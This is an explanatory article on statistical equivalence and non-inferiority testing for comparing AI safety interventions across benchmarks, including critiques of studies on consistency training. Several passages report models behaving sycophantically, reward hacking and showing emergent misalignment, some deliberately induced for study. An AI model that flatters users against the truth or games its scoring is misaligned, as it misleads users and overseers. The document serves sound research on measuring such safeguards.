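# Testing whether two AI safety interventions perform alike across benchmarks: equivalence tests and statistical power

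## What a claim that two interventions perform alike has to show

An AI safety intervention is a change to an AI model or its surroundings meant to reduce a harmful behaviour, such as a training method, a system prompt (standing instructions a developer places before the user's text) or a filter on the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers usually compare interventions on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of scored questions, prompts or scenarios, and they often conclude that two interventions perform about equally well. Equivalence testing, a statistical method for assessing such claims, requires evidence that the difference between the two is smaller than an amount fixed in advance, called the equivalence margin, so failing to find a difference is not enough.

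*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) makes a typical claim that two interventions perform alike. It compares two ways of training language models to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt, such as a user's remark that he prefers answer A when A is wrong. Giving in to such a remark is a form of sycophancy. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to repeat the answer it gave without the cue, while activation consistency training (ACT) pulls the model's internal activations towards the values they had without the cue. According to the abstract, the two methods "reduce sycophancy equally well". The results section makes the looser claim that ACT often reaches a similar score on a measure combining resistance to sycophancy with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It adds that ACT tends to gain more in resistance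 to sycophancy than BCT does, and less on MMLU. By June 2026 the similarity was cited as background knowledge in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), which describes the two methods as leading to a "similar decrease" in sycophancy. A reader cannot tell from that phrase how large a difference between the methods the original experiments could have missed.

### An example and the basic terms

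Suppose a developer has two training methods, interventions A and B, both meant to make a model decline harmful requests. The developer trains one model with each and scores both models on the same ten benchmarks. A model passes an item when it behaves safely. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Level | What one unit is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A change meant to reduce a harmful behaviour | 2 (A and B) |
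| Run | One complete repetition of training with a fresh random seed | 1 per intervention, so 2 trained models |
| Benchmark | A set of items about one kind of behaviour | 10, the same for both models |
| Item | One scored question, prompt or scenario | 500 per benchmark, 5,000 in all, each pass or fail |

B's model has a higher pass rate on six benchmarks and a lower one on four. One model passes and the other fails on 12% of items, and this share is called the discordance rate.

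For example, on one benchmark, A's model passes 300 of the 500 items (60%) and B's passes 310 (62%), so B is 2 percentage points (pp) ahead. Both models pass 275 items and both fail 165. They disagree on the other 60, of which B's model passes 35 and A's passes 25.

The usual test starts by assuming that the two models have the same true pass rate, meaning the rate over an endless supply of items like these 500. This assumption is called the null hypothesis. If it is true, each of the 60 disagreements is as likely to favour one model as the other. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one. Sixty tosses of a fair coin split 35 to 25 or more unevenly, in either direction, about a quarter of the time, so p is about 0.25. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05, so this difference is not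 significant.

A confidence interval is more informative. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −1.0 to +5.0 pp. Intervals computed this way contain the true difference in 95% of repeated evaluations, and this one can be read as the range of true differences that the data do not contradict at the 5% level. That range includes both zero and a lead of nearly 5 pp.

A test can make two kinds of error. A false positive (type I error) is finding a difference between models that have the same true rate, and the 0.05 threshold limits how often that happens. A false negative (type II error) is missing a difference that exists. Power is the probability that a test gives a positive result when a stated truth holds. If B's model were 2 pp better, with the same discordance rate, an evaluation of 500 items would usually miss the difference. It would find a significant difference only about one time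 in four, and somewhat less often with the exact coin-tossing test.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

Smaller evaluations are more likely to miss a real difference. Suppose B's true lead is 5 pp, which most developers would care about. The test misses it about one time in ten with 500 items and about seven times in ten with 100. With 40 items, the models would typically disagree on about five, and the result would not be significant even if all five favoured B (p = 0.0625). A developer who wanted to report that the models perform alike could therefore get that result by testing on fewer items. Singh (2026) states the limiting case in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*: "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable".

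Statisticians have complained for decades about people reading a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, granted that significant results in large medical studies are sometimes clinically unimportant, but thought that misreading non-significant results was a far greater problem. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found that almost all of the 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect" drew that conclusion from a non-significant test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, still count the error among the most widespread in the scientific literature.

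A non-significant test can leave a large difference possible. In *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 6 safety failures in 72 cases when the model ran under an added orchestration policy and 1 in 72 when it ran without one. The difference is not significant (p = 0.116), but the 95% interval for the increase in failures runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points. *PresenceBench* presents the imbalance as hypothesis-generating and does not claim that the policy reduces or improves safety, which seems right. Reporting only "no significant difference in safety failures" would have been accurate, but many readers would have taken it as reassurance, even though the interval includes an increase of 15 failures per 100 cases.

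### How drug regulators met the problem

A non-significant difference is not reliable evidence that two interventions perform alike, even when the study had enough power to detect a difference that matters. In drug regulation, the manufacturer of a generic drug has to show that its product reaches the bloodstream about as well as the brand-name original. For years the standard analysis was to test for a difference, find none, and then check that the study had an estimated 80% power to detect a difference big enough to matter. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) showed that under this rule a product could fail because its study was more precise. In the paper's example, differences of up to 20 units were acceptable. An observed difference of 10 units passed with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of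 6 but failed with a standard error of 2, because the added precision made the difference significant.

The alternative that Schuirmann defended, building on earlier work by Westlake and by Hauck and Anderson, reverses the null hypothesis: the test assumes that the products differ by at least the margin, and the data must reject that assumption. His procedure uses two one-sided tests (TOST), one against each end of the margin. With each test at the 5% level, the procedure passes exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Schuirmann noted that a failure to pass does not show that the products differ, and that a further study of the same two products might establish that they are equivalent. The same logic is still used in the rule that Tomek and colleagues cite, under which two drugs are bioequivalent when the 90% interval for the ratio of their average measurements falls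 between 0.80 and 1.25.

Because an equivalence test reverses the null hypothesis, its 5% limit applies to the chance of declaring two interventions alike when they differ by the margin or more. In an ordinary test, the limit applies to the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist. Wrongly declaring two interventions alike is usually the more serious mistake for a developer about to swap one safeguard for another.

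### Four claims and four verdicts

Write d for the true difference, B's pass rate minus A's, and m for the margin. Papers that compare interventions may be making any of these claims:

- A and B differ: d is not zero.
- B is better: d is above zero.
- B is non-inferior to A, that is, not worse by more than the margin: d is above −m.
- A and B are equivalent: d lies between −m and +m.

Researchers often test for a difference and, when they don't find one, claim equivalence. But equivalence needs its own test, and since either test can succeed or fail, a comparison can end in four ways. Lakens illustrates them with four intervals drawn against a pair of bounds. The table below does the same for pass rates, with a margin of 2 pp chosen for illustration and a discordance rate of 12% throughout. The test for a difference succeeds if the 95% interval excludes zero, and the test for equivalence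 succeeds if the 90% interval stays between −2 and +2 pp.

| Verdict | Items | Observed lead of B | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different only | 500 | +4.0 pp | +1.0 to +7.0 | +1.5 to +6.5 |
| Equivalent only | 5,000 | +0.4 pp | −0.6 to +1.4 | −0.4 to +1.2 |
| Different and equivalent | 20,000 | +1.0 pp | +0.5 to +1.5 | +0.6 to +1.4 |
| Neither (inconclusive) | 500 | +2.0 pp | −1.0 to +5.0 | −0.5 to +4.5 |

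The last row is the benchmark from the example. Its result is inconclusive, since it supports neither a difference nor equivalence. Even equal scores would not have shown equivalence, because with 500 items and this much disagreement, the 90% interval around a lead of zero runs from about −2.5 to +2.5, which is wider than the margin.

Two interventions can be both significantly different and equivalent if the data are precise enough to show that a difference exists and that it is too small to matter by the declared standard. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, used more than eleven thousand paired trials and notes that at such sizes even a trivial effect will produce an interval that excludes chance. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, equivalence tests between the languages passed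 for all twelve models that scored above the floor, while paired tests on a subset of the tasks found a significant gap for four of them, at most 4.8 pp. The equivalence margin was 10 pp, which matched the tolerance of the benchmark's difficulty bands. A safety team would probably find that margin far too generous, and a gap of 4.8 pp could not have passed with a margin of 4 pp.

Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a compressed version that stores its weights less precisely to save memory, and tested each for both a difference and equivalence within 2 percentage points. Adding and subtracting the published counts gives 379 comparisons that showed only a difference, 110 that showed only equivalence, 11 that showed both, and 1,207 (about 71%) that showed neither and were therefore inconclusive. This percentage should not be applied directly to safety research, because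 compression is not a safety intervention, many of the benchmarks were small, and the collection includes only results that people chose to publish. It does suggest that inconclusive results are ordinary at the test sizes people actually use, and researchers who aren't in the habit of reporting results as "inconclusive" will tend to call them "similar" instead.

### Which claim a decision needs

Some decisions don't require full equivalence. A developer who wants to replace an intervention already in use, or to choose the cheaper of two, only needs to know that the new or cheaper one is not much worse. These are questions of non-inferiority, where a large difference matters only if the intervention is worse.

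On the inconclusive benchmark, the 90% interval for B's lead has a lower end of −0.5 pp. This is above −2, so the data establish that B's model is not worse than A's by more than 2 pp on items of this kind. They do not establish the reverse, because A's model might be as much as 4.5 pp worse than B's. If A is in use and B is the candidate to replace it, this benchmark gives no reason against the switch. If B is in use and A is attractive because it costs less, the benchmark does not yet support switching. Two-sided equivalence is needed when a paper claims that two methods are interchangeable, or when nobody has decided which would replace which.

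Claims that a safety fix leaves capability intact are non-inferiority claims too, though papers seldom call them that. Irpan and colleagues report that BCT reduced sycophancy without harming performance on MMLU. On two of their models, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B, accuracy rose by about two standard errors, so a loss large enough to matter is unlikely. When accuracy barely changes, the claim depends on whether the lower end of the confidence interval rules out a loss larger than the developer would accept. A non-significant drop in accuracy does not prove that the fix is harmless, and the same limit applies to a non-significant difference between A and B.

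### Alike in what sense

Before computing an interval, researchers have to decide what exactly they claim is alike. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) separates several questions that machine learning researchers tend to treat as one. For example, a company building an instrument to classify blood cells needs the best single classifier, because every instrument will use it, whereas a company selling an e-mail program that keeps relearning what its user regards as junk needs the best learning algorithm, because each user will end up with a different classifier.

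The narrowest claim about two safety interventions covers only the two models trained with them. A lab choosing which of two finished models to deploy needs only this comparison, and the intervals above are sufficient for it because they account for chance in which items the benchmark contains.

A paper that recommends a training method to other people makes a claim about the two methods in general. Those people will train their own models, with other seeds and perhaps other data, and their results will vary. Dietterich lists the choice of training data and the randomness inside the learning algorithm among the sources of variation that a comparison of algorithms has to cover, and points out that a test on one trained model per algorithm does not measure them directly. The developer in the example has only one run per intervention, and adding more items cannot show whether a second run of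 A would score 1 pp or 6 pp away from the first.

The widest target is the behaviour that the benchmarks stand for. To claim that A and B are equally good at preventing harmful compliance is to treat the ten benchmarks as samples from a larger range of situations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws a related distinction at the level of individual questions. Its *New Report*, which announced its February 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, separates benchmark accuracy, the performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, the performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection of questions, and NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalizing to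 new kinds of situation is harder still. Dietterich called the comparison of algorithms on new domains perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning, and for that question the example's sample size is ten benchmarks, not 5,000 items.

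## Reading a tally of wins and losses across benchmarks

When the sample is ten benchmarks, the simplest summary is a tally of wins and losses. B's model is ahead on six and behind on four. Because a tally records only which model was ahead, it has the advantage of not assuming that a 2 pp lead on a benchmark of harmful requests matters as much as a 2 pp lead on a benchmark of sycophancy. But ten win-or-lose outcomes contain very little information, and readers tend to read too much into a 6–4 split.

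### The sign test

The sign test's null hypothesis is that each intervention is equally likely to win on any benchmark, as in the toss of a fair coin. The test also assumes that results on different benchmarks are independent. Under these assumptions, ten benchmarks can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences of wins and losses. The number of sequences with exactly k wins for B is the binomial coefficient 10!/(k!(10 − k)!), which gives 210 sequences with six wins, 120 with seven, 45 with eight, 10 with nine and 1 with ten. That makes 386 sequences with six or more wins for B and, by symmetry, another 386 with six or more for A. The two-sided p-value for a 6–4 split is therefore 772/1,024, or 0.75. The only less lopsided result is a 5–5 split, which has a probability of about 0.25.

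The same counting gives the number of wins B needs for significance at the two-sided 5% level. The last column shows how often B would get at least that many if its true win rate on benchmarks of this kind were 80%.

| Benchmarks | Wins needed | p at that tally | p with one win fewer | Power if B truly wins 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible (5 of 5 gives 0.0625) | – | – | 0% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.031 | 0.219 | 26% |
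| 7 | 7 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 21% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.070 | 17% |
| 9 | 8 | 0.039 | 0.180 | 44% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.021 | 0.109 | 38% |
| 12 | 10 | 0.039 | 0.146 | 56% |
| 15 | 12 | 0.035 | 0.118 | 65% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.041 | 0.115 | 80% |
| 30 | 21 | 0.043 | 0.099 | 94% |

With five benchmarks, the result is not significant even if B wins all five. With ten, B has to win at least nine, and an intervention that truly wins four benchmarks out of five will do so in only 38% of studies. Power falls as the number of benchmarks rises from six to eight, because B must win every benchmark at each of those sizes, and winning all of them gets harder as the number grows. These figures assume that the benchmarks are independent. When benchmarks overlap in what they measure, lopsided tallies arise by chance more often than the table implies.

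For the developer's 6–4 tally, the exact 95% interval for B's chance of winning a benchmark runs from 0.26 to 0.88, so the tally is compatible with B winning anywhere from about a quarter to about seven-eighths of benchmarks. B would win six or more of ten only 2.5% of the time if its true chance were 0.26, and six or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.88.

Much of this weakness comes from discarding the results on individual items. If each benchmark has 500 items and the models disagree on 12% of them, B would win 80% of benchmarks with a true lead of about 1.3 pp on every one. McNemar's test, which applies the same coin-tossing test to the items on which the models disagree, would detect that lead across all 5,000 items in about 75% of studies, compared with fewer than 40% for the tally.

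### Why an even tally does not show likeness

If the tally had been 5–5, the 90% interval for B's chance of winning would still run from 0.22 to 0.78, even though the p-value would be 1 and a paper might well report that the two interventions were evenly matched.

A researcher could try to do better by applying an equivalence test to the win rate, declaring in advance that any rate between 0.4 and 0.6 counts as even. If the true rate is exactly 0.5, the number of independent benchmarks needed for 80% power is about

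(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 214.

Here 1.645 sets each of the two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and 1.282 allows a 10% chance of failing at each limit. The variance of one fair coin toss is 0.25, and 0.1 is the distance from 0.5 to either limit. Even with wins and losses exactly equal, it would take roughly 70 benchmarks for the 90% interval to fit between 0.4 and 0.6.

The result would be hard to interpret anyway, because the win rate depends on the size of the benchmarks as well as on the models. If B were better by 0.4 pp on every benchmark, it would win about 60% of benchmarks with 500 items each and more than 99% of benchmarks with 50,000. Most developers would call that difference immaterial in both cases.

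Large differences in opposite directions can also produce an even tally. If B's model were 10 pp better on five benchmarks about cyberattacks and 10 pp worse on five about self-harm, the tally would be 5–5 and the average difference zero. More data would not change either number, and a developer who swapped one intervention for the other based on these results would make a serious mistake.

### Ties and one-sided tests

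Exact ties are common enough that the tally needs a rule for counting them. If the two models in the example had the same true pass rate, they would tie on about one benchmark in twenty, and more often on shorter benchmarks. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, argued that ties support the null hypothesis and that researchers should split them evenly between the two sides, ignoring one if the number of ties is odd. Many researchers drop ties instead.

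The choice can decide the verdict, as Demšar's own worked example shows. It compares two versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 datasets. The version with a tuned setting did better on ten datasets, worse on two and equally well on two:

- Dropping the ties gives 10 wins of 12 (p = 0.039).
- Splitting them gives 11 of 14 (p = 0.057).
- Counting them against the tuned version gives 10 of 14 (p = 0.18).

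Demšar reported the 11 of 14 as significant at the 5% level, but the exact two-sided calculation does not support this. The discrepancy comes from his table of critical values, which is labeled two-tailed but uses one-sided 5% values for up to 22 datasets. By this table, 5 of 5 and 7 of 8 are also significant, although their exact two-sided p-values are 0.0625 and 0.070. Anyone who has used the table for a small tally should recompute the result, which takes one line in most statistical software.

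A one-sided test counts only splits in one direction, which halves the p-value. Five wins out of five then give a p-value of 0.031, while eight out of ten give 0.055, still just above the 0.05 threshold. This is legitimate if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the results and would treat a lopsided tally the other way as no finding. Comparisons between two safeguards rarely meet the second condition, because a developer would want to know if the new one was worse.

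### Using the size of each lead

The sign test gives a lead of 0.2 pp the same weight as a lead of 20 pp. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes some account of size. Suppose B's leads on the ten benchmarks, in percentage points, are +2.2, +2.0, +1.4, +1.0, +0.8, +0.4, −0.2, −0.6, −1.2 and −1.8, an average of +0.4. The test ranks the leads from 1 for the smallest to 10 for the largest, ignoring direction, and adds up the ranks separately for B's wins and A's wins. B's six wins have ranks 10, 9, 7, 5, 4 and 2, which sum to 37. A's four wins have ranks 8, 6, 3 and 1, which sum to 18.

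Under the null hypothesis, each rank is equally likely to fall on either side, which again gives 1,024 equally likely arrangements. The result is significant at the 5% level only if the smaller sum is 8 or less. A sum of 18 gives p = 0.38, so the result is still inconclusive. No 6–4 split of ten benchmarks can be significant on this test, because even if A's four wins were the four smallest leads, the sum would be 10 and p would be 0.084. An 8–2 split can be significant if A's two wins are small. Five benchmarks are still too few, because p is 0.0625 even when one intervention wins all five.

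On Demšar's 14 datasets, the tuned version's wins were mostly large and its losses small, giving rank sums of 93 and 12. The smaller sum was well below the limit of 21 for 14 datasets, so the Wilcoxon test found a clear difference, whereas the sign test's result had been borderline.

Unlike the sign test, the test based on ranks assumes that leads are distributed symmetrically around zero under the null hypothesis, so that a lead of any given size is as likely to favour A as B. If each intervention won half of the benchmarks but A's leads were much larger, most of the high ranks would go to A, and the test would tend to reject the null hypothesis.

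This is a realistic worry for safety interventions, which may help slightly on most kinds of request and fail badly on one. For example, B might lead on nine benchmarks by between 0.2 and 1.8 pp, averaging 1 pp, and trail on the tenth by 20 pp. B would then be significantly better by the sign test (9 of 10, p = 0.021) but not by the Wilcoxon test (p = 0.084), and it would trail by 1.1 pp on average across all ten. The large loss is probably what a developer most needs to know about, but the Wilcoxon test would have given the same p-value if that loss had been 2 pp.

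### Demšar's advice

Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon test for comparing two classifiers over several datasets, unless the datasets are numerous or there is reason to think the differences follow a normal distribution. He mainly criticized the paired t-test, which tests whether the average difference is zero. He objected that differences on unrelated datasets may not be comparable in size, that the t-test needs roughly normal differences when there are fewer than about 30 datasets, and that a few extreme results can distort it. He thought the sign test "too weak to be generally useful".

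To support this, Demšar drew ten datasets at random from 40 real ones, 1,000 times, biasing the selection by varying amounts towards datasets that favoured one algorithm. The Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis more often than the t-test in almost all cases, and the sign test rejected it much less often. The experiment can't show which rejections were correct, because the true differences were unknown, and Demšar deliberately reported no error rates. It is therefore decent evidence that the Wilcoxon test is more sensitive on data like these, but weaker evidence that it is more accurate.

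Demšar's advice seems right for its original purpose, testing whether one general-purpose algorithm tends to beat another, but it applies less well to safety. Limiting the influence of extreme results helps when one odd dataset would otherwise dominate the average, but an extreme result on a safety benchmark may be the finding that matters. Demšar could also reasonably describe his datasets as usually independent, since they came from unrelated fields such as medicine and wine classification. Ten benchmarks of harmful compliance have much more in common, so their results are less likely to be independent.

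Demšar warned against counting only the wins that are individually significant, which some researchers do on the theory that the rest are noise. He asked readers to imagine an algorithm that beats another on all of 1,000 independent datasets, but never significantly. Each win could be luck, but it's hardly credible that all of them were. Counting only significant wins would give a score of 0–0. The developer's ten benchmarks would also come out at 0–0, since the largest lead, 2.2 pp, is not significant with 500 items and typical disagreement, and a reader could easily mistake that score for a draw.

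In a 2008 reply in the same journal, García and Herrera accepted the basic procedures as correct. They focused on more powerful methods for comparing every pair among many classifiers, so they did not change the advice on comparing two.

### A safety study built on sign tests

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied the sign test to training runs instead of benchmarks. Consistency training methods, such as BCT and ACT, train a model to be consistent across different prompts or samples. They tested whether seven such methods make misbehaviour more or less common in models that already misbehave.

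The researchers first fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to show one of four failures:

- reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored;
- emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad advice leads to broadly harmful answers;
- reliance on a spurious correlation, here between mentions of "ambiance" in restaurant reviews and positive ratings;
- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

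They then applied a consistency method and measured the failure rate again. Because the changes varied so much between runs, they used the share of runs in which the failure rate fell as the main measure. For each of the 28 combinations of method and failure, they compared that share with 50% using a two-sided sign test. To allow for the number of tests, they divided 0.05 by 28 (a Bonferroni correction), giving a threshold of 0.00179. Six combinations had p-values below this threshold. The table shows three of these and four of the others.

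| Failure | Method | Runs in which the failure rate fell | p | Below 0.00179 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | ACT | 20 of 20 | 0.000002 | Yes |
| Emergent misalignment | BCT | 19 of 20 | 0.00004 | Yes |
| Sycophancy | Self-confidence | 4 of 27 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| Reward hacking | Diverse decoding | 20 of 27 | 0.019 | No |
| Spurious correlation | ACT | 6 of 20 | 0.115 | No |
| Spurious correlation | BCT | 14 of 20 | 0.115 | No |
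| Spurious correlation | Self-refinement | 14 of 27 | 1.0 | No |

The study concludes that consistency training tends to suppress reward hacking and emergent misalignment while amplifying sycophancy. ACT and BCT had near-unanimous tallies and very large average changes, such as a fall of 55 percentage points in reward hacking under ACT, so those methods very likely had a real effect on the models tested.

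Other results depend more on the decision to count signs. Self-confidence trains the model on whichever of three sampled answers it assigned the highest probability, and diverse decoding uses a separate ranking model to choose among answers generated in three different ways. On the 25 or so runs with smaller models, self-confidence raised sycophancy by an average of 4.2 pp (standard deviation 12.0), and diverse decoding cut reward hacking by an average of 27.7 pp (standard deviation 28.6). Counting signs treats the first change as established and the second as only suggestive. A t-test on the summary figures reverses those verdicts, because the first change is less than two standard errors from zero and the second is nearly five. Africa and Mani argue that signs are the more robust summary when results vary this much. That is a fair defence, but it is still odd to treat the much smaller change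 as the better established one.

A run counted as suppression only if the failure rate fell, so an unchanged rate counted the same as a rise. Four of the 27 sycophancy runs counted as suppression, and some of the other 23 may have been ties. The total number of runs is not entirely clear, since the text gives 602 but the pooled results for the four failures add up to 682.

A tally well above 50% can show that retraining changed the models without showing that consistency had anything to do with it, so the comparison with 50% supports a narrower claim than the study's title suggests. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned models on their own single most likely answers, without scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of those runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Africa and Mani conclude much the same, attributing most of the suppression to training on self-generated text.

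The most serious problem is that the runs may not be independent. The 27 runs in a full set came from seven base models, five of them trained with five random seeds each and the two largest with one. Runs that share a base model may well move together. Across the five methods that work by generating training labels, sycophancy rose by 19.8 pp on average in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and hardly changed in the version already trained to follow instructions. The ACT and BCT runs used at most five base models. If runs of the same base model always won or lost together, 20 of 20 would be no stronger evidence than 5 of 5, which has a p-value of 0.0625. The runs probably fall somewhere between that extreme and full independence, but the published p-values assume full independence. If each of the seven base models counted as one run, no result in the study could reach the 0.00179 threshold,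 which requires at least 11 independent runs.

Pooling across methods makes this problem worse. For sycophancy, the study combines all seven methods and reports that the failure rate fell in 43 of 174 runs, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹. But the methods shared the same starting models, of which there were at most 27, so a peculiarity of one starting model could appear in the tally seven times. The p-value is therefore not believable, although the direction of the result is, given that six of the seven methods had tallies of 35% or lower.

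The study comes closest to claiming equivalence in its pooled tally for spurious correlations. The failure rate fell in 86 of 173 runs (p = 1.0), which the appendix describes as "genuine neutrality". If the runs were independent, the 90% interval for the share would be about 0.43 to 0.56, which would meet the standard of 0.4 to 0.6 used above. But the pool includes ACT, under which reliance on the spurious cue rose by 9.5 pp on average, and BCT, under which it fell by 13.2 pp. Their tallies of 6 and 14 out of 20 cancel exactly. The appendix notes that the two methods went in opposite directions, and the main text limits its strongest claim of neutrality to the five label-generating methods, each with an average change of less than 4 pp. Even for these methods, an average near zero is not enough to show equivalence. Diverse decoding had an average change of −3.9 pp with a standard deviation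 of 12.1, so with about 25 runs the 90% interval runs from roughly −8 pp to zero, well past the study's own 5 pp threshold for a change that matters.

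## Setting the equivalence margin

The wider the margin, the weaker the claim of equivalence. Across all 5,000 of the developer's items, the 90% interval for B's lead runs from −0.4 to +1.2 pp, so the test shows equivalence with a margin of 2 pp but not with a margin of 1 pp. The right margin depends on how much extra harm someone is prepared to accept, so it can't be determined by statistics. A developer can justify a margin in roughly three ways: by the decision at stake, by the number of extra harmful outputs the margin would allow, or by how much of a proven gain it would preserve.

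### The smallest difference that would change a decision

The most direct method is to ask the decision-makers, before they see any results, how much worse B would have to be for them to keep A. Suppose B costs half as much to run. They might switch without hesitation if B let through one more harmful request in 200, debate it at one in 100, and refuse at one in 50. The margin is then 0.5 percentage points, the largest difference they would treat as immaterial.

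The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives similar advice in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). It expects the margin to be smaller than the smallest clinically important difference, and it asks drug companies to cite earlier trials in which researchers judged a difference of a given size to be irrelevant. An AI developer could similarly check its launch records to see which regressions it accepted and which stopped a release.

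Regulators differ on whether a new treatment's other advantages can justify a wider margin. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), allows for a wider margin if the new drug is shown to have an important advantage, such as fewer side effects. EMA does not accept assumed advantages as grounds for a wider margin when a company is planning a trial, and advises the company to demonstrate them separately. EMA's rule seems better suited to a claim such as "B refuses fewer harmless requests", because a developer can test that claim and might otherwise assert it without evidence.

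### Extra harmful outputs at the planned volume of use

A developer who knows roughly how people will use the model can calculate a margin from the harm it would permit:

m = H / R

Here R is the number of requests of the tested kind in some period, and H is the largest number of extra harmful outputs the developer would accept in that period.

Suppose an assistant receives 2 million requests a day and one in 2,000 is for the kind of help the benchmark covers, so R is 1,000 a day. A margin of 2 pp would allow up to 20 extra harmful outputs a day, or about 7,300 a year. If the developer's review team can deal with only 10 more a day, the margin is 10/1,000, or 1 pp. If usage grows fivefold but the team's capacity stays the same, the margin falls to 0.2 pp. Halving the margin requires about four times as many benchmark items.

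This calculation's weak point is its assumption that a difference on the benchmark carries over to real use. Many benchmarks contain unusually difficult prompts. If the two models behave differently only on hard requests, and only one real request in ten is that hard, a 2 pp difference on the benchmark means 2 extra harmful outputs a day instead of 20. The calculation can also underestimate the harm, because attackers who find a weakness in B will keep using it. Developers should state the conversion they assumed and check it against logged traffic if they can.

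The formula also counts every harmful output equally, so insults and instructions for making weapons each need a separate H. The worst outputs are usually rare, so a margin in percentage points may be larger than their failure rate.

### Keeping part of a proven gain

Drug regulators often start from what the old treatment achieves. FDA defines two quantities:

- M1 is the whole effect that the old treatment can be relied on to have, compared with no treatment.
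- M2 is the largest loss of that effect that would be clinically acceptable. It can never be larger than M1.

The FDA normally takes M1 from the lower end of the 95% interval for the old drug's effect in past placebo-controlled trials, because the best estimate might be too high. The 95% interval from the new trial must then rule out that the new drug is worse than the old one by M2 or more.

FDA illustrates the method with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Pooled trials showed that an older drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo. The lower limit of that estimate, 2.1 points, became M1. FDA decided that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The trial of reteplase against streptokinase ruled out an increase in deaths of that size, and FDA approved the drug.

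The same steps work for a safety intervention. Suppose that on a benchmark of 500 items the model with no intervention fails 100 (20%) and A's model fails 40 (8%). A fixed 70 of the original failures and introduced 10 new ones, so the two models disagree on 16% of items. The gain is 12 pp, and its standard error is

√((0.16 − 0.12²) / 500) = 0.017, or 1.7 pp.

The 95% interval runs from 8.7 to 15.3 pp, so M1 is 8.7 pp. If B must keep at least half of M1, M2 is 4.3 pp. The next table shows how these figures depend on the size of the evaluation that established A's gain.

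| Items used to measure A's gain | 95% interval for the gain | M1 | M2 (half of M1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 to 19.5 pp | 4.5 pp | 2.3 pp |
| 500 | 8.7 to 15.3 pp | 8.7 pp | 4.3 pp |
| 2,000 | 10.3 to 13.7 pp | 10.3 pp | 5.2 pp |

Weak evidence about A, the old intervention, leads to a stricter margin for B. This is sensible because a developer then can't get an easier test by measuring A badly.

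The developer then compares B with A. If the upper end of the interval for B's extra failures is 3 pp, B has kept at least half of the gain A can be relied on to provide. If it is 6 pp, B is better than no intervention but may have lost more than half of that gain. If it is 10 pp, B may have no effect at all. The FDA is strict about M1 and more flexible about M2, so it might accept a result slightly above M2 if it was still well below M1.

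Choosing what fraction of the old effect to keep is a matter of judgement. Drug companies complained that FDA's 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and the trade publisher Citeline reported in *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* that the final version offered no new definition. EMA raises the more serious objection that a fraction of the old effect does not by itself justify a margin, because losing a large part of a large benefit may still be unacceptable.

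The objection applies here because a margin of 4.3 pp would let the failure rate rise from 8% to 12.3%, an increase of about half. With 1,000 relevant requests a day, and assuming that the benchmark matches real use, this would allow 43 extra harmful outputs a day, but the review team can handle only 10. The fraction is therefore most useful as an upper limit on the margin, and the developer should use the smaller margin of 1 pp. By EMA's formula, this would preserve (8.7 − 1)/8.7, or 88%, of the gain that A can be relied on to provide.

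The method works only for outcomes that the old intervention improves. If a safeguard might make the model worse at mathematics, there is no gain to base the margin on, so the developer has to decide directly how much loss is acceptable.

### When the old intervention may no longer work

Using M1 from an earlier evaluation assumes that A still has the effect it had then. FDA calls this the constancy assumption and gives the example of ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs. Trials repeatedly showed that adding them to the treatments of the time reduced deaths from heart failure. Doctors have since added other drugs to the standard treatment, and FDA notes that nobody knows whether adding ACE inhibitors to these newer treatments would still have the same effect.

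Safety interventions have the same problem whenever the underlying model or the attacks change. Suppose a newer base model fails only 10% of items with no intervention, while the version with A still fails 8%, so A now gains only 2 pp. With the old margin of 4.3 pp, B could fail 12% of items and still be non-inferior to A, despite being worse than no intervention.

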